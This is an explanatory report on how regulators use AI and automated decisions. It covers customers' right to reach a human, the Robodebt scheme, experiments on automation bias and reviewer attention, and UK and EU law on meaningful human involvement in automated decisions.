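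California has passed a law giving customers the right to a human agent, as *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reported in September. According to *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers private businesses with annual revenue above $500 million. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes. It can instead call back within one business hour or set an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue.

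The law does not cover public bodies, so a Californian will have a stronger right to reach a person at a large airline than at a state regulator. Consumers in the European Union have no general right to reach a person instead of a company's chatbot, although the chatbot can't be the only way to contact the company, as Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains. A bill in the US Congress, which is also about businesses, would require companies to offer a transfer to a person on request, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds and Rights to a Human*. Public bodies can adopt a similar standard without a law.

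The main objection is cost. An early version of the California bill allowed only five minutes, and the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised the bill's time limits as too rigid. Demand for staff varies a lot. Suppose 40 people an hour normally ask a data protection regulator for a person, and each request takes ten minutes. Seven staff can handle that. On the morning after a large bank leaks its customers' data, 120 people an hour ask for a person, and the regulator would need 20 staff to keep up. If it employs 20, most of them will have little to do on an ordinary day, but with only seven, the queue after the leak will grow by almost 80 people an hour.

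Appointments solve much of this problem because the regulator can spread the calls over the following day. They suit a business owner with a question about a licence much better than a woman with a violent partner, who may be in the room when the phone rings. A regulator with few staff should therefore offer everyone an appointment and keep some staff free for contacts that can't wait.

### Contacts that should go straight to a person

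A care worker who writes that a resident has unexplained bruises is disclosing harm, even if the worker phrases the message as a question about how to report it. A chatbot could answer accurately and the worker might still never send the report. A member of staff can ask who is in danger, take down the details and start the regulator's response.

People in distress also need to reach a person, but software will miss some of them, as the DWP's letter scanner shows. The chatbot should therefore show a button for reaching staff at every stage, so that people don't have to use the right words to get help. At night, when staff may not be on duty, it should show emergency numbers straight away and leave a message for staff to read first thing in the morning.

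When someone asks about a legal deadline, the chatbot can show the published rule at once, since a person with a day left has no time to wait in a queue. The rule is often a single number, such as 28 days, but it is harder to work out when the 28 days began. That can depend on when a letter arrived or whether an earlier reply counted as a decision, so a member of staff should then confirm the date in writing. If the regulator has the power to extend the deadline, it should not count the wait for confirmation against the person who asked.

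Someone who disputes a decision needs a person who can read the file and either change the decision or pass it to someone who can. A chatbot without access to the file can only guess at the reasons, and a plausible guess could lead a restaurant owner to appeal on the wrong grounds. The owner needs such a person even before making a formal challenge, because disputes often start with a question like "Why did I get a 2?"

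The simplest way to find these contacts is to ask before the chat begins whether the person is reporting harm, facing a deadline or disagreeing with a decision. During the conversation, software can look for contacts that this question missed. It should transfer unclear cases to staff, because an unnecessary transfer takes only a few minutes of their time. Staff should receive the whole conversation so that the person doesn't have to explain what happened twice.

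## Why review weakens as volume rises: Robodebt and experiments on reviewers

In 2015, Australia's welfare department set out to find overpayments in hundreds of thousands of old benefit claims, far more than its officers could examine. It built a system that operated largely without them. Australians called the scheme Robodebt, and it led to a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023).

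### What officers checked before Robodebt

For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A difference did not prove an overpayment, so an officer investigated before the department could claim a debt. Each year the department chose about 20,000 files with large differences and a strong likelihood of overpayment, according to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

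Officers needed those records because a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, while the tax office often had only a total for the year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Her employer reported A$13,000 for the year. Robodebt's software would divide this by 26 and treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It would then calculate that she owed some of her benefit back, although an officer with the pay records would have seen that she owed nothing.

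The department had averaged people's income before, but only in limited circumstances and often with their agreement. Under Robodebt, the software did so whenever a recipient failed to explain the difference, and could do so even when someone logged in and confirmed the employer's figure. The student might well have confirmed that she had earned A$13,000 that year, and nobody would have warned her that the software could then average it.

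Robodebt was rule-based software, not modern AI, as a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* also points out. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) contrasts rules that people write with systems that learn from data, which tend to behave less predictably. Anyone who read Robodebt's averaging rule could see its flaw, and government lawyers had raised the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. A trained model has no such rule to read, so its users depend more on people who review individual cases.

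### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many people in a year, so the old checks would have needed about 52 times as many staff. The scheme's savings depended on avoiding those checks. The department left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters and told officers to direct people to the website.

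Much of the officers' work therefore passed to the public. Recipients had to show that the tax office's figure was misleading, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and some letters went to old addresses.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. When a recipient did not reply, officers under the old system could go to the employer, but the new software averaged the recipient's income instead. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averages to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. It could also add a 10% penalty. By then, the press was reporting on families who had received debt notices at Christmas and on the suicide of a young man.

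People could still appeal to a tribunal, if they understood what had happened and felt able to challenge it. Some tribunal members ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department followed their instructions in those cases but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated, but officials gave him an explanation that the inquiry later found untrue. In April 2017, he reported that the system produced accurate debts from the available information.

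The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved only A$406 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. Running the scheme and winding it back cost A$971 million, for a net cost of about A$565 million, according to the inquiry's figures in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Several class actions followed. By June 2026, the cost to the government had passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

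Choosing not to make these checks did not remove the need for staff. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries caused by the missing checks.

But more staff alone would not have been enough. In 2015, the department ran a manual version in which employees handled the cases but still used the tax office's figure when nobody replied. Like the Dutch benefits officials, they were applying a bad rule. The old process had protected people because officers had to obtain better evidence before claiming a debt, a step the department could not carry out at 20,000 cases a week.

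The Royal Commission recommended that departments let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. It also recommended a clear route to review for the people affected, and asked the government to consider creating or expanding a body to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. Outside experts could find a flaw like averaging by reading the rule once, whereas a reviewer who sees one file at a time may take months to notice a pattern.

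### Forty minutes a file, then eight

Most regulators that adopt AI are likely to keep the same number of reviewers and give them more to review, rather than remove them as Robodebt did. Suppose an office has ten reviewers, each with 1,320 hours a year for this work, or 13,200 hours in total. An AI tool drafts a decision for each file, and 2% of the drafts contain a serious error. The number of files then rises from 20,000 a year to 100,000, which is about the number of people Robodebt's letters reached in five weeks.

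| | 20,000 files | 100,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each file | 40 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Drafts with a serious error | 400 | 2,000 |
| Share of errors caught (assumed) | 70% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 280 | 800 |
| Errors missed | 120 | 1,200 |

The number of files rises fivefold, but missed errors rise tenfold because there are five times as many errors and each is twice as likely to get past the reviewer. If the reviewers still caught 70% of the errors, they would miss 600.

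The office would need 50 reviewers to keep spending 40 minutes on each file. If it looked for a better tool instead, and reviewers still caught only 40% of errors, the tool's error rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.2% to bring missed errors back to 120.

The office may not notice that anything has gone wrong, because nobody has counted the 1,200. Its reviewers now correct 800 drafts a year instead of 280, and a manager could present this as proof that human review is working better than ever.

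The fall from 70% to 40% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the work being reviewed. An ICO officer can easily compare a name and address with the original email in eight minutes, but that is hardly enough time to compare an inspection report with several pages of notes. Experiments have also found reasons besides lack of time why people miss errors they are capable of catching.

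### Automation bias

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from medicine. In a 2023 experiment, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly, and even the most experienced rated fewer than half correctly.

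These were specialists doing a familiar task. An official who reviews a draft decision usually has documents to check it against, which should make some errors easier to find. But checking them takes time, and an official who has eight minutes for each file may read only the draft.

Experiments closer to government work have been less alarming. Researchers in the Netherlands gave people a prediction that a teacher would perform badly or well, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers found no evidence that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert, and a second experiment gave the same result.

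This is only partly reassuring. The experiments tested whether people give a machine's advice special weight, but even reviewers who don't may accept an AI's draft because they are short of time, just as a busy manager might sign a colleague's letter without reading the file.

Disagreeing also tends to take more effort than agreeing. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that experts may have to defend overruling an AI if the decision turns out badly, so agreeing can seem safer. Workload adds to this pressure. If a reviewer has eight minutes for each file but needs 24 to investigate and write up a disagreement, each one uses up the time for two other files.

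The Ministry for Regulation warns that reviewers can become so used to AI outputs that they gradually stop examining them closely. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 drafts has some reason to expect the next to be fine too. The ministry therefore tells regulators to check regularly how reviewers handle the outputs, as well as how accurate the outputs are. A short trial could miss the problem because the reviewers are still new to the tool and know somebody is watching.

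### Following advice that fits

Reviewers may also accept advice more readily when it matches what they already think. The second Dutch experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

This is selective adherence, but the evidence that civil servants do it is weaker than people sometimes suggest. The researchers did not find it when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can help, though it may fade once the scandal is out of the news.

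A different experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, found that Dutch police officers did follow advice selectively. It used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, software that suggests where or how police should act. Officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their intuitive professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

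An officer with good instincts can therefore protect the public from a bad recommendation. But if the officer and the software share a mistaken assumption, the officer will approve the mistake with more confidence than before. Suppose an AI wrongly marks 100 complaints as trivial. If a reviewer would also have thought 60 of them trivial at first glance, and looks closely only when a label is surprising, the review can correct at most 40.

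This overlap is likely to be largest when developers train a model on the office's own past decisions. If officers have always taken care home complaints less seriously when they came from relatives who complained often, the model will probably learn to do the same, and its output will look right to those officers. The office would do better to have people from outside the team review some of its files, because they are less likely to share the team's habits.

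The police experiment also suggests that explanations may not make people question advice they already agree with. A plain reason can still help an official decide what to ask, as it might have done in the Dutch benefits office.

### Errors that become rare

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial images of luggage for banned items. When the share of images containing an item fell from 50% to 1%, they became four times as likely to miss one, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

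The difference can be even larger for very rare items. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Volunteers and game players have little at stake, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested experts at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer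 cases*. Since the images were the same, the radiologists could evidently recognise many of the cancers they missed at work.

Lapses of attention seem to explain part of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that people missed the rare ones mainly because their minds had wandered. People also sometimes press the button for "nothing there" too quickly, then realise that they did see something. They can correct this mistake if the system lets them change their last answer, so review software should make it easy to reopen the file a reviewer has just approved.

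Most other remedies have done poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Making people respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only an occasional burst of frequent targets, with feedback on the answers, improved detection, and it also produced more false alarms. Extra time may therefore be necessary for a good review but not sufficient. Going back to 40 minutes a file would let reviewers read the evidence but would not keep them attentive.

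The low-prevalence effect does not appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a study from January 2026, still calls the effect stubborn and notes that it also affects airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards.

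All of these experiments involved looking for something in a picture or on the road. A reviewer who checks an AI's draft reads and compares facts, so the size of the effect could be quite different. It would probably be largest for quick checks that resemble a search, such as scanning a list of "routine" complaints for a sign of danger. It should be smaller when the reviewer must do a specific task for each file, such as finding the date of a letter and calculating a deadline, which is harder to do while thinking of something else.

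If the effect does carry over, improving an AI tool will make its reviewers less useful. Suppose the tool that drafts 20,000 decisions a year improves, and the share of drafts with a serious error falls from 2% to 0.5%, or from 400 drafts to 100. If reviewers then catch 40% of the errors instead of 70%, they miss 60 a year, down from 120. The public is still better off, but the ten reviewers now find only 40 errors a year instead of 280, or one for every 330 hours of work instead of one for every 47.

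A regulator could reasonably decide that those hours would do more good elsewhere. It could also place known mistakes among the real cases to keep reviewers alert and measure what they catch. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each scan, though in an office with eight minutes for each file, a second reader would take up four of them.

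### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on AI for long enough might become less able to do the work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

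The AI might not have caused the fall. The doctors had not been randomly assigned to use it, and patients may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. The doctors may therefore have been tired or short of time. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. If the workload was responsible, the study is evidence that volume weakens human performance, with or without AI.

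A newer trial in Norway did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth) of five millimetres or more.

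| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the researchers removed it, the group's detection rate was still higher than at the start. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, because the doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only a small share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors had not lost skill, but it is not clear that they learned anything lasting from the AI. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

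The trial was too small to settle the matter. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points between the first and last phases, almost as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

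These doctors also did the examination themselves, with AI pointing things out. An official who goes from writing decisions to approving them gives up much more of the task, so the colonoscopy studies may understate the risk for regulators. Changes in the official's work also take longer to appear than three months or even three years. A person who has written inspection reports for 20 years will probably still know how to read one critically after two years of editing AI drafts.

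New staff are the greater worry, since they may never acquire the skill. The Ministry for Regulation describes a New Zealand tool that helps advisers navigate long legal and policy documents when they assess applications. Staff say it helps newer advisers close gaps in their knowledge. The Norwegian trial suggests a simple way to check whether those advisers are learning: have them assess some applications without the tool. If their work is good only when they use the tool, they are not yet able to review its output.

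### When review improves results

Human review sometimes improves decisions, as it did in the social policy experiment and among the best tenth of the bail judges, though not in the Boston pilot. Whether it helps therefore depends a good deal on who is reviewing and what they have to work with.

It helps if the reviewer has evidence that the software lacks. The Australian officers could correct the tax office's figure because they had the power to ask employers for pay records. A reviewer who sees only the yearly total and the resulting debt could not tell, even after an hour on the file, that the student owed nothing. As an office's workload grows, gathering this evidence is often the easiest step to drop, because the file looks complete without it.

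Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. In Wolfe's experiments, the successful remedy combined frequent targets with feedback, so people learned immediately what they had missed. Officials seldom get such feedback. If a reviewer approves a draft that wrongly closes a complaint, and the complainant gives up, the reviewer will never hear about the mistake and may take the silence as a sign of good work.

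In the mammogram experiment, the same kind of expert caught 70% of cancers when they were rare and 88% when they were common, which suggests that reviewers also need to encounter errors often enough to keep catching them. An office can make errors more common in the files reviewers see by giving them the files most likely to contain errors, such as those with missing documents or those where two AI models give different answers.

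In the office with 100,000 files and 2,000 errors, reviewers could instead spend 40 minutes on each of the 20,000 most doubtful files and leave the other 80,000 alone. If those 20,000 files contained 80% of the errors, and the reviewers caught 70% of them, they would find 1,120, which is 320 more than if they spent eight minutes on every file. But if the doubtful files contained only half of the errors, the reviewers would find 700, which is 100 fewer. The doubtful files would have to contain about 57% of the errors for the two approaches to find the same number.

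The office can't know which side of that point it is on without also reviewing some of the other 80,000 files. It also has to decide whether it can accept nobody looking at the rest. That may be reasonable when an error means an email goes to the wrong team, but much less so when it means somebody gets a demand for money. Either way, the office could no longer promise that a person checks every case.

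## When the law requires a human decision

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main British law on personal data, gives people extra rights when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. Suppose the office with 100,000 files is in the UK, makes decisions this serious, and has its reviewers read only the 20,000 most doubtful files. People in the other 80,000 cases would then have legal rights that people in the reviewed cases lack.

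Parliament rewrote these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old Article 22 banned significant decisions by software alone, with a few exceptions. Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026, generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards. The ICO describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

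### The test and the four safeguards

Article 22A of the UK GDPR sets a two-part test. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on a person or an effect of similar weight. It is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person, for example by predicting how reliable they are.

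If a decision meets both parts of the test, Article 22C requires four safeguards. For example, if a council's software refuses to renew a taxi driver's licence, the council must give him information about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. He can use these rights only after the refusal, so he may be out of work while he waits for somebody to look at his case.

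Article 22B also prohibits software from taking a significant decision alone if the decision relies even partly on special category data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin and religion, unless one of a few conditions applies. A regulator could realistically rely on the person's explicit consent, or on a substantial public interest together with a law that requires or authorises the decision. The restriction matters to complaints bodies because people often mention an illness to explain how a mistake affected them. If software uses that detail to judge harm, the regulator probably can't let it close the complaint on its own without meeting one of these conditions.

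Ministers can also change what counts as meaningful human involvement without a new act of parliament, because Article 22D lets them define it in regulations. Bodies that process personal data to investigate crimes, including some regulators, follow similar rules in the Data Protection Act 2018, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Under those rules, whether an official has meaningfully reconsidered a decision depends partly on how far profiling produced the new conclusion, so an official who ran the same model again and signed the result would probably not have done enough.

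### What makes a person's involvement meaningful

The UK GDPR does not explain what "meaningful" means. The fullest official interpretation is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance from 31 March 2026 (ADM stands for automated decision-making). It gives five criteria, which it does not treat as a complete list. The person involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this has a real impact on the outcome;
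- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- know enough, through training and qualifications, to understand how the system works, what it produces and where it can go wrong; and
- consider the information that the decision was based on.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. The ICO considers spot checks insufficient because the cases nobody checks have had no human involvement. An office that reviews one file in five can't describe the other four as human decisions, even if the software was very accurate in the sample.

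The person must also be involved before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. A review that happens only on appeal comes too late, and the ICO gives the example of a bank whose staff look at an automated credit decision only when the customer challenges it. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement, and watching totals on a dashboard as a manager wouldn't either.

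In the ICO's example of a decision that passes, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has often been late, and a manager reviews the records before deciding whether to issue a warning. This review is easy because the manager has only a few times to check, and they are the same ones the software used. An official reviewing a risk score built from 150 indicators has a much harder job, and the ICO accepts that profiling can be difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge.

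Most of the criteria concern what a reviewer is able to do, but experiments show that able reviewers still miss errors. The radiologists who read mammograms with wrong AI suggestions had the training, authority and images they needed, yet the suggestions often misled even the most experienced of them. A regulator could therefore meet the criteria on paper even if its reviewers approve almost everything. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved. A name and a time show only that somebody pressed a button, so a useful record would include what evidence the reviewer opened and what they concluded from it.

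The guidance is still a draft. The ICO's *Technology* page, which lists its planned guidance, gave "Winter 2026" as the date for the final version, and the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. By then, a new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body still uses the initials ICO.

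Once the guidance is final, the ICO will withdraw the previous version and use the new one to develop a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It was also collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). The code will carry more weight than the guidance because the ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law. Until the code is in place, the five criteria are a good indication of what the ICO expects, but a court could read the law differently.

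### A fine, a licence, a rating and a closed complaint

The test gives quite different results for four things regulators commonly do, assuming in each case that software takes the decision and nobody reviews it first.

| Decision | Who could have the four safeguards | Is the decision significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A sole trader, but not a company | Yes, it has a legal effect |
| Licence refusal | A taxi driver, but not a company that runs pubs | Yes, it has a legal effect |
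| Care home rating | Usually nobody, because a company runs the home | Perhaps, if one person owns the home or the report blames an identifiable manager |
| Closed complaint | The person who complained | It depends on what they stand to lose |

The ICO lists fines and licence refusals as examples of legal effects, but the draft also says that applying a rule a person has already set may not be a decision by the software. Its example is a shop that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. Suppose a council's software sends a £100 fine to every street trader who returns a form after 31 March. The council could argue that the people who wrote the rule made the decision. But if a language model reads each trader's explanation and judges whether it is a reasonable excuse, the software is clearly making a decision.

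Robodebt shows why the final guidance should draw this line more carefully. Its software followed a fixed rule, but also analysed each person's income and calculated what they owed. The ICO lists working out a tax liability as a legal effect, which suggests a calculation like this should count. If it didn't, an agency could apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people without having to offer them the safeguards.

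The same distinction applies to licence applications. A council applies a simple rule when it returns a taxi driver's form because it has no signature, but refusing him a licence because a model classed his doctor's letter as not showing that he is fit to drive requires a judgement about him. The letter is also health data, so the council would need to meet a condition in Article 22B before it could let software alone refuse the licence.

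A care home's rating is mostly a judgement about an organisation. Residents and their families may rely on it, but the regulator has not made a decision about them. A manager has a better argument that the decision is about her and affects her significantly if the report makes clear that she was responsible for a failing, because the ICO says effects on reputation or employment can be significant. The question is not yet pressing because inspectors still decide the ratings, and Ofsted inspectors have to enter their judgement before its software drafts anything.

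The closed complaint is the hardest case. Losing the complaint may matter little to the woman whose former employer won't show her the data it holds on her if she is only curious, but if she needs the data for a compensation claim, she could lose that claim. According to the ICO's draft, access to essential public services is relevant, and a decision with little effect on most people can be significant for someone at risk.

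Software that closes complaints can't reliably tell these people apart, because they don't always mention what they stand to lose. The ICO sensibly advises organisations that can't confidently tell who will be significantly affected to apply the safeguards to everyone. A complaints office that followed this advice would have to tell people whenever software closed their complaint, and give them all a way to reach a member of staff. Having an officer read each complaint before closing it may then be hardly any more work.

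### Fewer rights when an official signs

These articles leave two large gaps for inspections and complaints. One is that data protection law protects only living people, so a restaurant company, however small, has none of the four safeguards when software fines or rates it. A cook who trades under her own name may have all four, but not if she trades through a company.

The safeguards also stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even if that person follows the software's advice. If reviewers in the office with 100,000 files spend eight minutes on every file, they miss 1,200 errors, and nobody gets the safeguards as long as the review counts as meaningful. If they concentrate instead on the 20,000 most doubtful files, they might miss only 880, but the office must then offer the safeguards in the other 80,000 cases.

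If 5% of those 80,000 people ask for a person to look at their case, and each review takes 40 minutes, the office will need about 2,670 more hours a year, or two more reviewers. It can avoid this extra work by choosing the other arrangement, but that one makes more mistakes.

This choice is risky because a court might decide that eight minutes was only a token review. The office would then have taken 100,000 solely automated decisions without offering anyone the safeguards. It would be safer to offer all four safeguards to everyone, whether or not an official approved the decision. Probably few people would ask for them compared with the number of files, and their cases would help the office find errors that its reviewers had missed.

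Other laws provide some protection. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from a London local government technology body and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that decisions outside these rules may still carry duties of human review and transparency. Many licensing decisions, for example, carry a right of appeal whether or not AI was used. But these rights vary between regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and warned that its gaps would leave some people without redress. The committee also heard that people often don't know that AI has affected them, so they may not seek a remedy.

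### What an official must find out about the software

Public law, the rules on how public authorities must take decisions, may fill part of this gap. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association on 2 December, Huq (2026) argues that officials who rely on AI already have a duty to find out whether it is fit for the job. The duty comes from a 1970s dispute about schools.

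The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which choose pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools, which don't. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It then had to select pupils before the school year started, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary doubted that the council could select them in time. He had the power to intervene if a council was acting unreasonably, so he ordered Tameside to carry out the old plan.

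The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock said the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

An official with a risk score can be in a similar position. The score indicates that a licence applicant may be dangerous, but the official does not know how often such warnings are right. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the powers the authority is using and how heavily it relies on the system. A tool that suggests which team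 should handle a letter would need much less investigation than one that recommends refusing a licence.

The authority could test the model once, retest it whenever the software changed, and give its staff the results in a form they could use, so the official would not have to test it personally. In the licence applicant's case, the official would want to know what data the developers used to train the model, how often it had been wrong about similar people, and whether anyone had tested the current version.

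Courts do not enforce this duty strictly. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the authority mainly decides what to look into. A judge can intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information (the *Wednesbury* standard), not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

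In the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, as Huq reports, the legal scholar Paul Craig argues that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is sufficient, and suggests more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard can be adequate, because when an authority relies heavily on an AI recommendation, information about the recommendation's reliability can become so central that deciding without that information is irrational.

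The two approaches would probably lead to the same result if an authority had done no testing, but they are more likely to differ if it had done a little. For example, a regulator might test a drafting tool on 20 old cases and find no serious omissions. Twenty cases are too few to rule out a fairly common fault, but a judge applying the *Wednesbury* standard might well accept that a reasonable authority could be satisfied with the test. Under Craig's approach, the judge could ask whether 20 cases were enough for a decision that might deprive somebody of their home or livelihood. Huq's argument is easier for a court to adopt because it needs no new standard, but Craig's would do more to address poor testing, which is likely to be more common than no testing.

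A court has already expected a public body to investigate its own software. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its duty to consider equality because it had never checked whether its facial recognition system was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. The ruling rested on equality law, so it does not establish Huq's broader argument, but it makes that argument seem more plausible.

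The duty to inquire would help with both gaps. A company can ask a court to review a public body's decision just as an individual can, and the duty applies when an official takes the decision. But a claim is expensive, and the claimant normally has three months to bring it. They also need to know that AI was involved, which the public records of government algorithms sometimes reveal. If they win, the authority may test the software and reach the same decision. A restaurant chain facing closure might still bring a claim, but somebody whose complaint about a late letter has disappeared probably won't.

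### Scores and deactivated drivers in the European Union

The EU has kept the older, stricter version of the rule. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that rest on explicit consent. An EU regulator that wants software to make such decisions alone will generally need a law that allows it.

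Two organisations could easily have avoided this rule by splitting a decision between them. In the SCHUFA case, a German bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. If that argument had succeeded, only the bank would have had a duty under Article 22, and it could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

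The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse a loan.

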